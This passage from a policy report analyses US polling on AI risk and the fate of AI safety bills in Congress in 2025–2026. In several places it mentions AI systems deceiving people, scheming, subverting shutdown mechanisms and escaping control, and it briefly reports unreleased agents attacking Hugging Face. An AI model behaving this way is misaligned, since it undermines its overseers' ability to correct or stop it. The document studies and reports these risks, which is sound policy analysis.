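The institute could answer the common objection that people fear AI because they don't understand it. Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until safe, compared with 49 percent of those who scored low. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so those who had already heard the case for AI risk would tend to do well.

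### Gallup's 97 percent

Gallup produced an even more impressive number in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97 percent of adults thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the interviews to April 25 through May 5, 2025.

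Only 54 percent said the government should create rules for the companies developing AI, while 53 percent wanted the companies to write shared rules and 16 percent would let each company write its own. Of the 97 percent who wanted rules, at least 43 points therefore came from people who did not ask the government to make them. An AI company's lobbyist could cite the 97 percent figure as easily as a safety group could.

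Another Gallup question is more useful because it presented a trade-off. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development and 11 percent were unsure. Republicans chose rules almost as often as Democrats (79 percent compared with 88 percent). But the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about hackers could have chosen the same answer. "Maintain" also implied that the rules already existed, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted.

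In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Supporters of a race with China could cite that result, although most respondents evidently wanted rules for AI as well as a US lead. The results on testing came closest to supporting a specific proposal. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 48 percent wanted the government to do it. This favored proposals for private auditors, such as the one the Center for AI Policy had made.

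### One ban, two alternatives

In 2025 advocates also quoted polling by the AI Policy Institute, which found that 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 73 percent supported mandatory government approval before deployment. A later poll by the same institute shows how much such results can depend on the alternative respondents are offered.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Voters had to choose between the ban and one other policy, and the institute tried two alternatives:

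| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points, from 63 percent, when voters could choose standards instead. A group that wants a prohibition can therefore truthfully tell a congressional office that voters favor one by more than three to one, and a group that wants only standards can just as truthfully cite about the same margin against it. The AI Policy Institute concluded that the 63 percent were mostly objecting to leaving AI unregulated, which is the most natural reading of the two results.

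The standards option had an advantage, though, because it promised guardrails to prevent AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. Voters who believed the promise had little reason to want a ban too. MIRI would reply that nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligent system. The poll can't show how voters would have chosen if the question had included that claim. The result also suits the institute, because its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, lobbies for testing and security rather than a ban.

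In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This doesn't strictly contradict the 21 percent, since AI could become more powerful than today's without becoming smarter than people. But voters could agree with the statement without giving anything up or comparing it with another policy, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative.

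Answers changed less on a question about local data centers. Fifty-seven percent preferred banning them to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to allowing them with guardrails.

### Polls for and against the moratorium

Both sides used polls in the 2025 fight over state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) presented a survey by the firm Echelon Insights. The interviews ran from May 20 to 22, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polled voters with YouGov for *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. It polled again in November, when Republicans were trying to attach preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. On the other side, TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, hired Morning Consult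 for its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

| Sponsor | Sample and date in 2025 | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters, May 20–22 | A provision in the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years | 59% opposed |
| TechNet | 2,065 registered voters, June 3–4 | "A single national development policy" for AI, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
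| Institute for Family Studies | 763 people who had voted in 2024, June 18 | Legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favor, 27% not sure |
| Institute for Family Studies | American voters, November | Adding a block on state regulation to "a military spending bill" | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |

TechNet's result does not contradict the other polls, because TechNet asked a different question. Its respondents chose between national and state policies, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting any national policy in their place. A voter could prefer national rules and still want states to act until Congress wrote them. When the AI Policy Institute offered that position in June 2026, half of voters chose it. Another 20 percent would let states keep setting their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar them from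 regulating AI.

TechNet's original question also gave people no way to say they didn't know. Another question, on whether a national standard would help America set standards for the world, did offer that answer, and 22 percent chose it. After asking the original question, TechNet's interviewers mentioned that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether people agreed with a series of statements, nearly all of them in favor of national rules. They then repeated the original question, and 76 percent preferred a national policy, five points more than before. TechNet led its announcement with the higher figure. Since the one-sided statements had moved the result so little, the original pair of choices probably mattered more.

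The moratorium's opponents also used loaded questions. In the Echelon survey, 81 percent agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." When the pollster asked about the provision directly, 59 percent opposed it. Common Sense Media quoted the higher figure in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, which announced a petition with Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups.

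Even so, the responses to direct questions made it somewhat easier politically for Republicans to oppose their leaders. Republican voters opposed the provision by 50 percent to 31 percent in the Echelon survey, and Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points in the June poll for the Institute for Family Studies. In that poll, 27 percent were unsure, and many voters had probably not heard of the moratorium.

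Free-speech advocates also had a counter-poll, on a narrower subject. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reported that 81 percent were concerned that officials could abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. Forty-seven percent said protecting political speech was the top priority, even if some deceptive content got through. A member of Congress who opposed some AI regulation on these grounds could cite this poll.

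### Concern and importance

Polls by organizations with no bill to promote also found that the public was wary, but less united. The Pew Research Center, which does not take positions on policy, found in April 2025 that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to the Future of Life Institute. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from October 7 to 16, starting two days after the institute's poll ended. It described their views as mixed, with people seeing both risks and benefits. In June, Gallup asked adults whether AI was just another technology people would learn to use or something very different that "threatens to harm humans and society." They split 49 percent to 49, according to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025).

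Support for regulation seems to hold up after people hear the arguments against it. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August and had them consider arguments for and against each proposal. On testing AI programs used in areas like health care and hiring, between 59 and 69 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Yet the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the same survey, reports overwhelming support for such regulations in both parties. This is better evidence of a settled opinion than responses to a one-sided question, though it concerns the AI that banks and hospitals use, not superintelligence.

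Poll questions about catastrophe are often easy to agree with. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked in September whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, but a person can think that about almost any powerful technology. In March, YouGov found that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race, well below the two-thirds who told Bryson Gillette that potential extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction would be a good reason to stop without expecting it to happen.

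None of these questions measured how much people cared about AI compared with prices, health care or immigration. A voter can favor a pause and never choose a candidate because of it. To measure how much an issue matters to voters, a pollster has to ask them to rank issues, or to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any. Neither Bryson Gillette nor Morning Consult reported asking either kind of question.

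Common Sense Media came closer by asking whether the moratorium affected voters' support for the budget bill. Fifty-two percent said it made them less likely to support the bill, and 15 percent said it made them more likely. But many of the 52 percent may have disliked the bill already and could have given that answer without changing their minds. A congressional office that had seen thousands of voters angry about Medicaid would have learned little from the poll about whether any of them would vote based on AI policy.

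### Where Congress heard the numbers

Advocates put polls in front of lawmakers. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025), in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a public letter mostly from state legislators, used the AI Policy Institute's 82 percent figure to argue against the moratorium. That figure was about a new federal agency, so it did not show support for state laws. They later described it as "the 82% of Americans who think AI needs oversight," a much broader claim. They also cited a Pew finding that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI.

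In the fall, Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* combined the group's own poll with others from Gallup, Pew and the Institute for Family Studies as part of a campaign against a bill by Ted Cruz. By April 2026, the volunteers' *AI Safety Briefing* listed four figures from three polling organizations: 97, 80, 73 and 64 percent. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* put the 97 percent first among its "key stats to drop," without mentioning how few of those respondents wanted the government to write the rules.

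Members of Congress used poll results much less. On June 3, 2025, five days after the Echelon poll came out, Merkley spoke on the Senate floor against the moratorium. The speech (Merkley 2025, *AI Civil Rights Act*) cited the letters from state legislators and attorneys general but no poll. Two letters from large coalitions to congressional leaders in the last days of June also cited no polls. State officials probably persuaded senators more than polls did, since a senator may know them personally and need their help at the next election.

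Bernie Sanders did cite polls, though not to explain a vote. In a 2026 post on X, he contrasted Congress's inaction with Gallup's 97 percent and a finding that 70 percent thought AI was moving too fast, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. His earlier Senate speech in February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), relied on scientists and AI executives to warn of an existential threat, and the only poll it cited was about teenagers using AI for companionship. Hawley, a senator from Missouri, opened *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) with hundreds of the state's residents packing a high school gymnasium for a municipal meeting, rather than with a national poll.

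No member of Congress is known to have cited a poll as the reason for a vote on AI in 2025. Members prefer to say they voted on principle, so polls could have reassured some members privately, but a group would find that hard to prove.

### Do polls change what legislators do?

Research on Congress gives advocates good reason to think offices need better information about public opinion. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior staffers in 91 congressional offices about their constituents' views on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. Four in five said constituent opinion was extremely or very important to their advice, yet staffers regularly misjudged it, often thinking their constituents were more conservative than they were. Staffers who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups made larger errors. In an experiment within the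 survey, staffers were more likely to consider a letter representative of constituent opinion if it came from a business than if it came from an ordinary constituent. Fewer than one in ten of the staffers invited took part, and Democratic offices were overrepresented, but the sample otherwise resembled Congress fairly closely.

State politicians made similar mistakes. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, drew on surveys of 3,765 politicians and found that state politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. The conservative tilt is less certain in more recent research. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Alex Furnas discussed evidence that political elites tend to assume the public shares their own opinions. An aide who finds the risk of extinction from AI absurd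 would then expect voters to agree, and a good poll might correct that.

Two sets of experiments tested whether better information changes what legislators do, with differing results. In 2008, the political scientists Butler and Nickerson polled more than 10,000 New Mexicans on the governor's spending proposals. They sent district results to a random half of the state's legislators, who were then much more likely than the other half to vote as their constituents wished. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) later reanalyzed the experiment because legislators might have shared the results with colleagues. If they did, comparing the two halves would not accurately measure the effect of receiving the results.

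Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had far less success. They invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent opened it in the first study and 2.3 percent in the second, and those who did were no better at judging those opinions.

The difference may be that the New Mexico legislators got results from their own districts shortly before a vote on the same proposals, whereas the dashboard covered opinion in general and legislators had to go and look at it. Most AI polls in 2025 resembled the New Mexico experiment only in that advocates delivered the numbers themselves. The samples were national. The Future of Life Institute's 2,000 respondents average fewer than five per House district, too few to measure opinion in any one district. There was also no vote on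 superintelligence that the results could inform. The moratorium polls were more likely to matter because there was a vote on it, but they too were national.

Some offices now have other ways to learn what constituents think. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, describes offices that record constituents' messages in databases, ask local interests for their opinions, and can use district-level estimates from polls. A group would help a staffer more by bringing a district estimate than by bringing another poll showing a national majority.

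### AI as an election issue in 2026

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In June, 56 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18 percent said the reverse. In the same poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, which does not show that it would decide their own vote.

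The Institute for Family Studies asked more directly about elections. It surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states, five of them Republican-leaning, and reported that voters were willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* says that these voters would oppose even Republicans who wanted to speed AI up. The state samples make this survey more useful to a senator than most of the 2025 polls, and it shows that AI could become a campaign issue. However, the institute also opposed the moratorium, and respondents were answering hypothetical questions in a survey about AI. On election day, they would be choosing between candidates who differed on many other subjects, usually with party labels beside their names.

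## Bills that took up catastrophic-risk proposals

In 2025 members of Congress introduced several bills containing ideas that extinction-risk advocates had promoted, and the defense act that became law that December included parts of two of those bills. An advocacy group's proposal may leave recognizable wording in a bill, but none of the sponsors is known to have credited a group with the wording.

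### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on September 29, 2025. It dealt more directly than any other bill that year with the dangers these groups feared. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program, partly classified, for testing the most advanced AI systems. Testers would try to defeat each system's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated attacker, and outside experts would also assess the systems where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

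The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The wording of this threshold comes almost word for word from Biden's revoked executive order on AI. The threshold could become outdated as developers learn to train capable systems with less computing power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

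The Senate bill would require developers to join the Energy Department's AI risk program and hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, including a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. But a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests found that it deceives its operators. The Center for AI Policy's model legislation would have let a federal office refuse permission for a release.

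The duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps toward training an advanced system, so the department could examine a model long before its release. But the bill gives the department no power to stop the training or the company's internal use of the model. The bill's limits on release therefore would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased agents.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these characteristics:

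- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, creating substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

Advocates usually reserve the term "superintelligence" for systems more capable than the bill requires. Many researchers would use "artificial general intelligence" for a system that only matched people at most tasks. The bill also makes danger part of its definition, so a company could argue that a very capable system didn't qualify because people could control it. Whether a system qualifies would have little effect, since the bill doesn't prohibit superintelligence. The program would study whether AI might become superintelligent, escape human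 oversight or threaten humanity's existence. It would then propose ways for the government to respond, "including potential nationalization."

The definition of loss of control is even broader. The bill lists seven kinds of behavior, any one of which qualifies. They include an AI system subverting a shutdown mechanism, pursuing goals its designers didn't intend, and behaving "contrary to its instruction," which chatbots do every day. Only one of the seven requires the behavior to be harmful to humanity. A definition this broad would be a poor basis for punishing companies, but it matters less in a program that mainly collects data.

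The department would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Possible sources of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, both sponsors talked about civil liberties and workers, and neither credited an outside group. They did not present their bill as a response to the risk of extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill within a day. Its president, Brad Carson, told FedScoop that Congress needed to get serious about oversight if AI could really "supersede human intelligence." His statement shows that the group liked the bill, but not that it helped write it.

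S. 2938 matches the published proposals of Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network more closely than those of any other advocate. The bill was introduced three months after his House testimony. It includes the classified testing he requested in that testimony and the possibility of nationalization, which he had raised in an earlier talk. The network later named the bill in a lobbying report.

But each idea had other possible sources. In their 2023 framework, Hawley and Blumenthal had already called for an independent body to license advanced AI. The administration's AI Action Plan supported federal testing for national security risks. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a program to develop artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. S. 2938 also treats harm to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets" as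 an adverse AI incident, which is much closer to the sponsors' stated concerns than to Beall's.

The bill also uses the term "scheming," which AI safety researchers apply to a system that hides its real aims. Someone familiar with that research probably helped with the definitions, but that person could have worked for an advocacy group, a company, a university or the Senate. An advocacy group could plausibly have influenced the text, but the sponsors have not credited one.

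S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and there is no sign that it got a vote. Legis1 wrote that the Senate was "advancing" the bill, but nearly every new bill goes to a committee. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later the sponsors asked congressional leaders to hold a vote. In their letter, the sponsors wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites.

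### Three narrower bills

Rep. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919, on June 11, 2025, with John Moolenaar, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign governments. The sponsors talked about Chinese espionage in an announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), which cited evidence that DeepSeek had copied insights from American models.

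The catastrophic-risk content of U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) is mostly in its detailed requirements. The playbook would cover AI that would pose a grave threat if stolen, such as systems that match human experts in nuclear and biological matters, hacking, autonomy or self-improvement. The NSA would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment.

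Some of the wording seems to come from AI companies. The bill directs the NSA to review developers' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies," terms that match the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Its list of dangerous abilities includes all four categories that OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked. It also calls for help from a federally funded research center that has studied how to protect AI models from hostile governments, a description that fits RAND, which published a report on the subject in 2024.

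The AI Policy Network also wanted security policies for data centers, according to Starr. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, MacKenzie announced in *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*. The veterans' group With Honor also endorsed it, in *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Its support shows that a bill against Chinese theft could attract allies with no particular interest in superintelligence.

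Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, which would help employees report dangers they had seen inside AI companies. According to Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill covers current and former employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law.

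The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) listed six organizations that endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including the Center for AI Policy, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Schweller (2025) reported in *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* that specialist whistleblower groups had been asking Congress for such a law over the previous year. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office cited AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which could discourage employees from speaking to Congress (*Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*). Grassley has championed whistleblowers for decades and would probably have been willing to sponsor the bill without support from any group worried about extinction, although such groups may have helped with details.

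All of them except the Center for AI Policy also joined 17 other organizations in signing a letter supporting the bill, according to a list on Capitol Releases. But LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows the bill still in the Senate's health and labor committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, S. 1705, in May 2025 to address chip smuggling. It would require exporters of controlled AI chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, from his office, Cotton spoke of protecting America's technological edge. The bill's connection to extinction risk is indirect. A government that can locate chips could also use that ability to enforce a limit on AI training, and MIRI's draft treaty depends on this kind of tracking.

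The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the bill with arguments Cotton could have made himself, saying that verification would let American companies export more chips while officials concentrated on smugglers. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of a hawkish national security think tank, also backed it. Bill Foster led the House version with Bill Huizenga of Michigan. Foster had toured the Center for AI Policy's exhibits in February 2025, but the visit probably does not explain his role, because none of the exhibits the center announced was about chips.

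The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. In July, supporters expected the Senate's annual defense bill to include it, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which called this a major victory for "China hawks." The Senate unanimously passed a related measure against chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed, according to the group's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

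| Bill | Lead sponsors | Catastrophic-risk content | Some supporters | Closest published proposal | Credit from sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Superintelligence, loss of control, scheming | Americans for Responsible Innovation, PauseAI US | Beall's classified testing program | None known | In Senate committee |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | LaHood, Moolenaar, Gottheimer, Krishnamoorthi | Theft of AI that is autonomous, improves itself or helps make weapons | Americans for Responsible Innovation, With Honor Action | AI companies' safety policies | None known | Narrower version enacted |
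| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley; Obernolte and Lieu in the House | Indirect, through reports of danger | Center for AI Policy, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Whistleblower groups' requests | Listed as endorsers only | In Senate committee |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton; Huizenga and Foster in the House | Indirect, through tracking of chips | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FDD Action | Action Fund's location verification | None known | Approved by House committee |

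The bills that made the most progress were about China. They had the least to do with the risk of losing control of AI, and many members of Congress wanted them for other reasons.

### What reached the defense act

Kraus (2026), who previously wrote the Center for AI Policy's newsletter, writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. In *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that pursue unintended goals, counted seven provisions that it thought directly addressed AI security hazards. Its approval suggests that safety researchers found something useful in the act.

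One of these provisions comes from the NSA playbook. A House intelligence bill had a section titled "AI security playbook" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a Senate version of LaHood's bill that asked for "guidance" instead, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly). The enacted text also uses "guidance" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025).

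Section 6601 directs the NSA to identify weaknesses that foreign governments could exploit to steal or sabotage advanced AI, and to publish guidance on preventing this. Congress kept H.R. 3919's protection against theft but dropped the hypothetical government project, the list of dangerous abilities and the question of when the government should get more involved in AI development. Those parts were most of what had interested people worried about superintelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee has since proposed more functions for the NSA's AI Security Center in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

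*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) is the provision closest to the groups' concerns. It set up a Pentagon committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that must meet at least every three months. The committee has to forecast how AI might reach artificial general intelligence, examine what adversaries are doing, and make policy for systems more advanced than today's.

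The section closely matches *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on July 31, 2025. The two texts have the same deadlines and almost the same list of members. It is unclear which came first, because Rounds sits on the Armed Services Committee, which approved its version of the defense act that month.

Congress changed Rounds's bill before enacting it. Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined the term. The enacted version gives the committee a vaguer name, omits the definition and drops a study of new ways to pay for such technology, such as loans and purchase commitments. It adds a requirement that the committee plan for reducing risks, preventing misuse and ensuring that people can override an AI system. This makes it more cautious than Rounds's bill, though it does not mention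 superintelligence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of this section. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the group traces the final text to Section 1626 of the Senate bill and Section 235 of the House bill. It describes its role in two other sections differently, saying it "directly advocated" for security standards for the Pentagon's AI systems and helped a section on assessing AI models survive negotiations between the chambers. These distinctions make the account more believable than a general claim of success. But the group doesn't say which words it suggested, and neither Rounds nor a House sponsor is known to have confirmed its role.

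Other organizations also wanted the committee. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, included it in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. According to Legis1, the AI Policy Network was lobbying on whether defense agencies were ready for artificial general intelligence. Rounds had his own long-standing interest, as one of the four senators behind the 2024 AI roadmap. Americans for Responsible Innovation probably influenced some of the wording, but the committee might well have been created without the group.

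Even so, this is the best evidence from 2025 that an advocacy group affected a law on advanced AI. The case meets the fourth level of the scale (text) and the sixth (enactment), but it lacks a credit from the sponsor that would connect the text and the law to the group. The group is also one of the least focused on extinction among the nine introduced at the start.

The law's practical effect may be small. Section 1535 requires Pentagon officials to plan for AI that people can't control, but it applies only to the Pentagon and expires at the end of 2027. The Pentagon has also decided to accept more of that risk. As Kraus pointed out, the department says in its AI strategy that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment."

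### The September 2026 talks

According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew over 100 million views within days and led three senators to support the same legislation. The senators were Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Republican leader John Thune.

Coxon's warning probably added urgency to the senators' talks on the bill, but the talks had begun without it. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill was already in progress and that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft. The title of a follow-up published the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), suggests that the senators had argued about the subject before.

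The draft would have been a significant change for Cruz, who had tried the year before to stop states from regulating AI. It would give AI developers a "duty of care," and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block unsafe models. In return, Cruz would get a federal override of state AI laws.

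Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats when describing the bill, but not loss of control, although BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that Coxon's fear of AI escaping control had prompted lawmakers to call for new rules. A duty to prevent harm might still cover loss of control, depending on how the final text defined the harms.

Companies' support is another explanation for the talks. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that week that several serious safety proposals were circulating, and that Congress should act before adjourning even if the policy was imperfect. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also called for more government oversight. Senators found it easier to consider a safety law when the companies it would regulate were asking for one. A company could also want the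 bill because a single federal standard would free it from stricter state laws.

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns publicly on September 9. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. On October 7 Cantwell published her own framework, which included a federal role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

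Other Republican leaders were less interested. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the election and warned against smothering American innovation. According to Solender, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX."

Sanders and Casar went much further than the Senate negotiators. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the two had announced their ban on superintelligence by September 4, so the reaction to Coxon's post can't have prompted it. Their bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval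 to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The second half of the definition is important because a system could be dangerous without being smarter than people at everything. But it would be difficult to apply, since regulators would have to judge whether a system could overthrow humanity without being able to test this directly.

Current employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Sanders could cite their support against the charge that only outsiders wanted a ban. Fortune still described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that couldn't agree even on far weaker rules.

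### Whether the earlier work helped

Green-Lowe had wanted a bill and a network of trusted advisers to be ready when something frightened Congress. The situation in September 2026 was close to the one he had imagined, and members had more proposals to choose from than in spring 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal had a complete bill that was almost a year old, Lieu and Moran had introduced their shutdown bill in July, and the FRONTIER Act offered broader rules.

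But when the alarm came, Senate leaders passed over Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and worked on a new draft by Cruz, who controlled the committee, and Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule. Having a text ready evidently mattered less than support from the people who decide which bills get votes. Green-Lowe had emphasized relationships as well as text, and advocates were among those commenting on the new draft. The groups' names and suggestions are not public, so the comments are evidence that advocates had access, but not that they influenced the draft.

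Lieu and Moran's bill has a clearer connection to the groups. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, it would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident such as a loss of control. Starr told donors in 2025 that Beall had briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence, and that Lieu, its vice chair, had shared Beall's post about the event. This counts as attention, the second level of the scale. Lieu had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, so he was already concerned, though the briefing could have encouraged him.

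Resemblances to the Center for AI Policy's model legislation are less persuasive evidence of influence. Sanders's bill would require approval before deployment, and Rep. Ro Khanna called in September for certifying new models, making companies liable and creating an agency. The model bill included all of these in some form. But Altman had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023, before the Center for AI Policy existed, so a member could easily have arrived at the same combination without reading the model bill.

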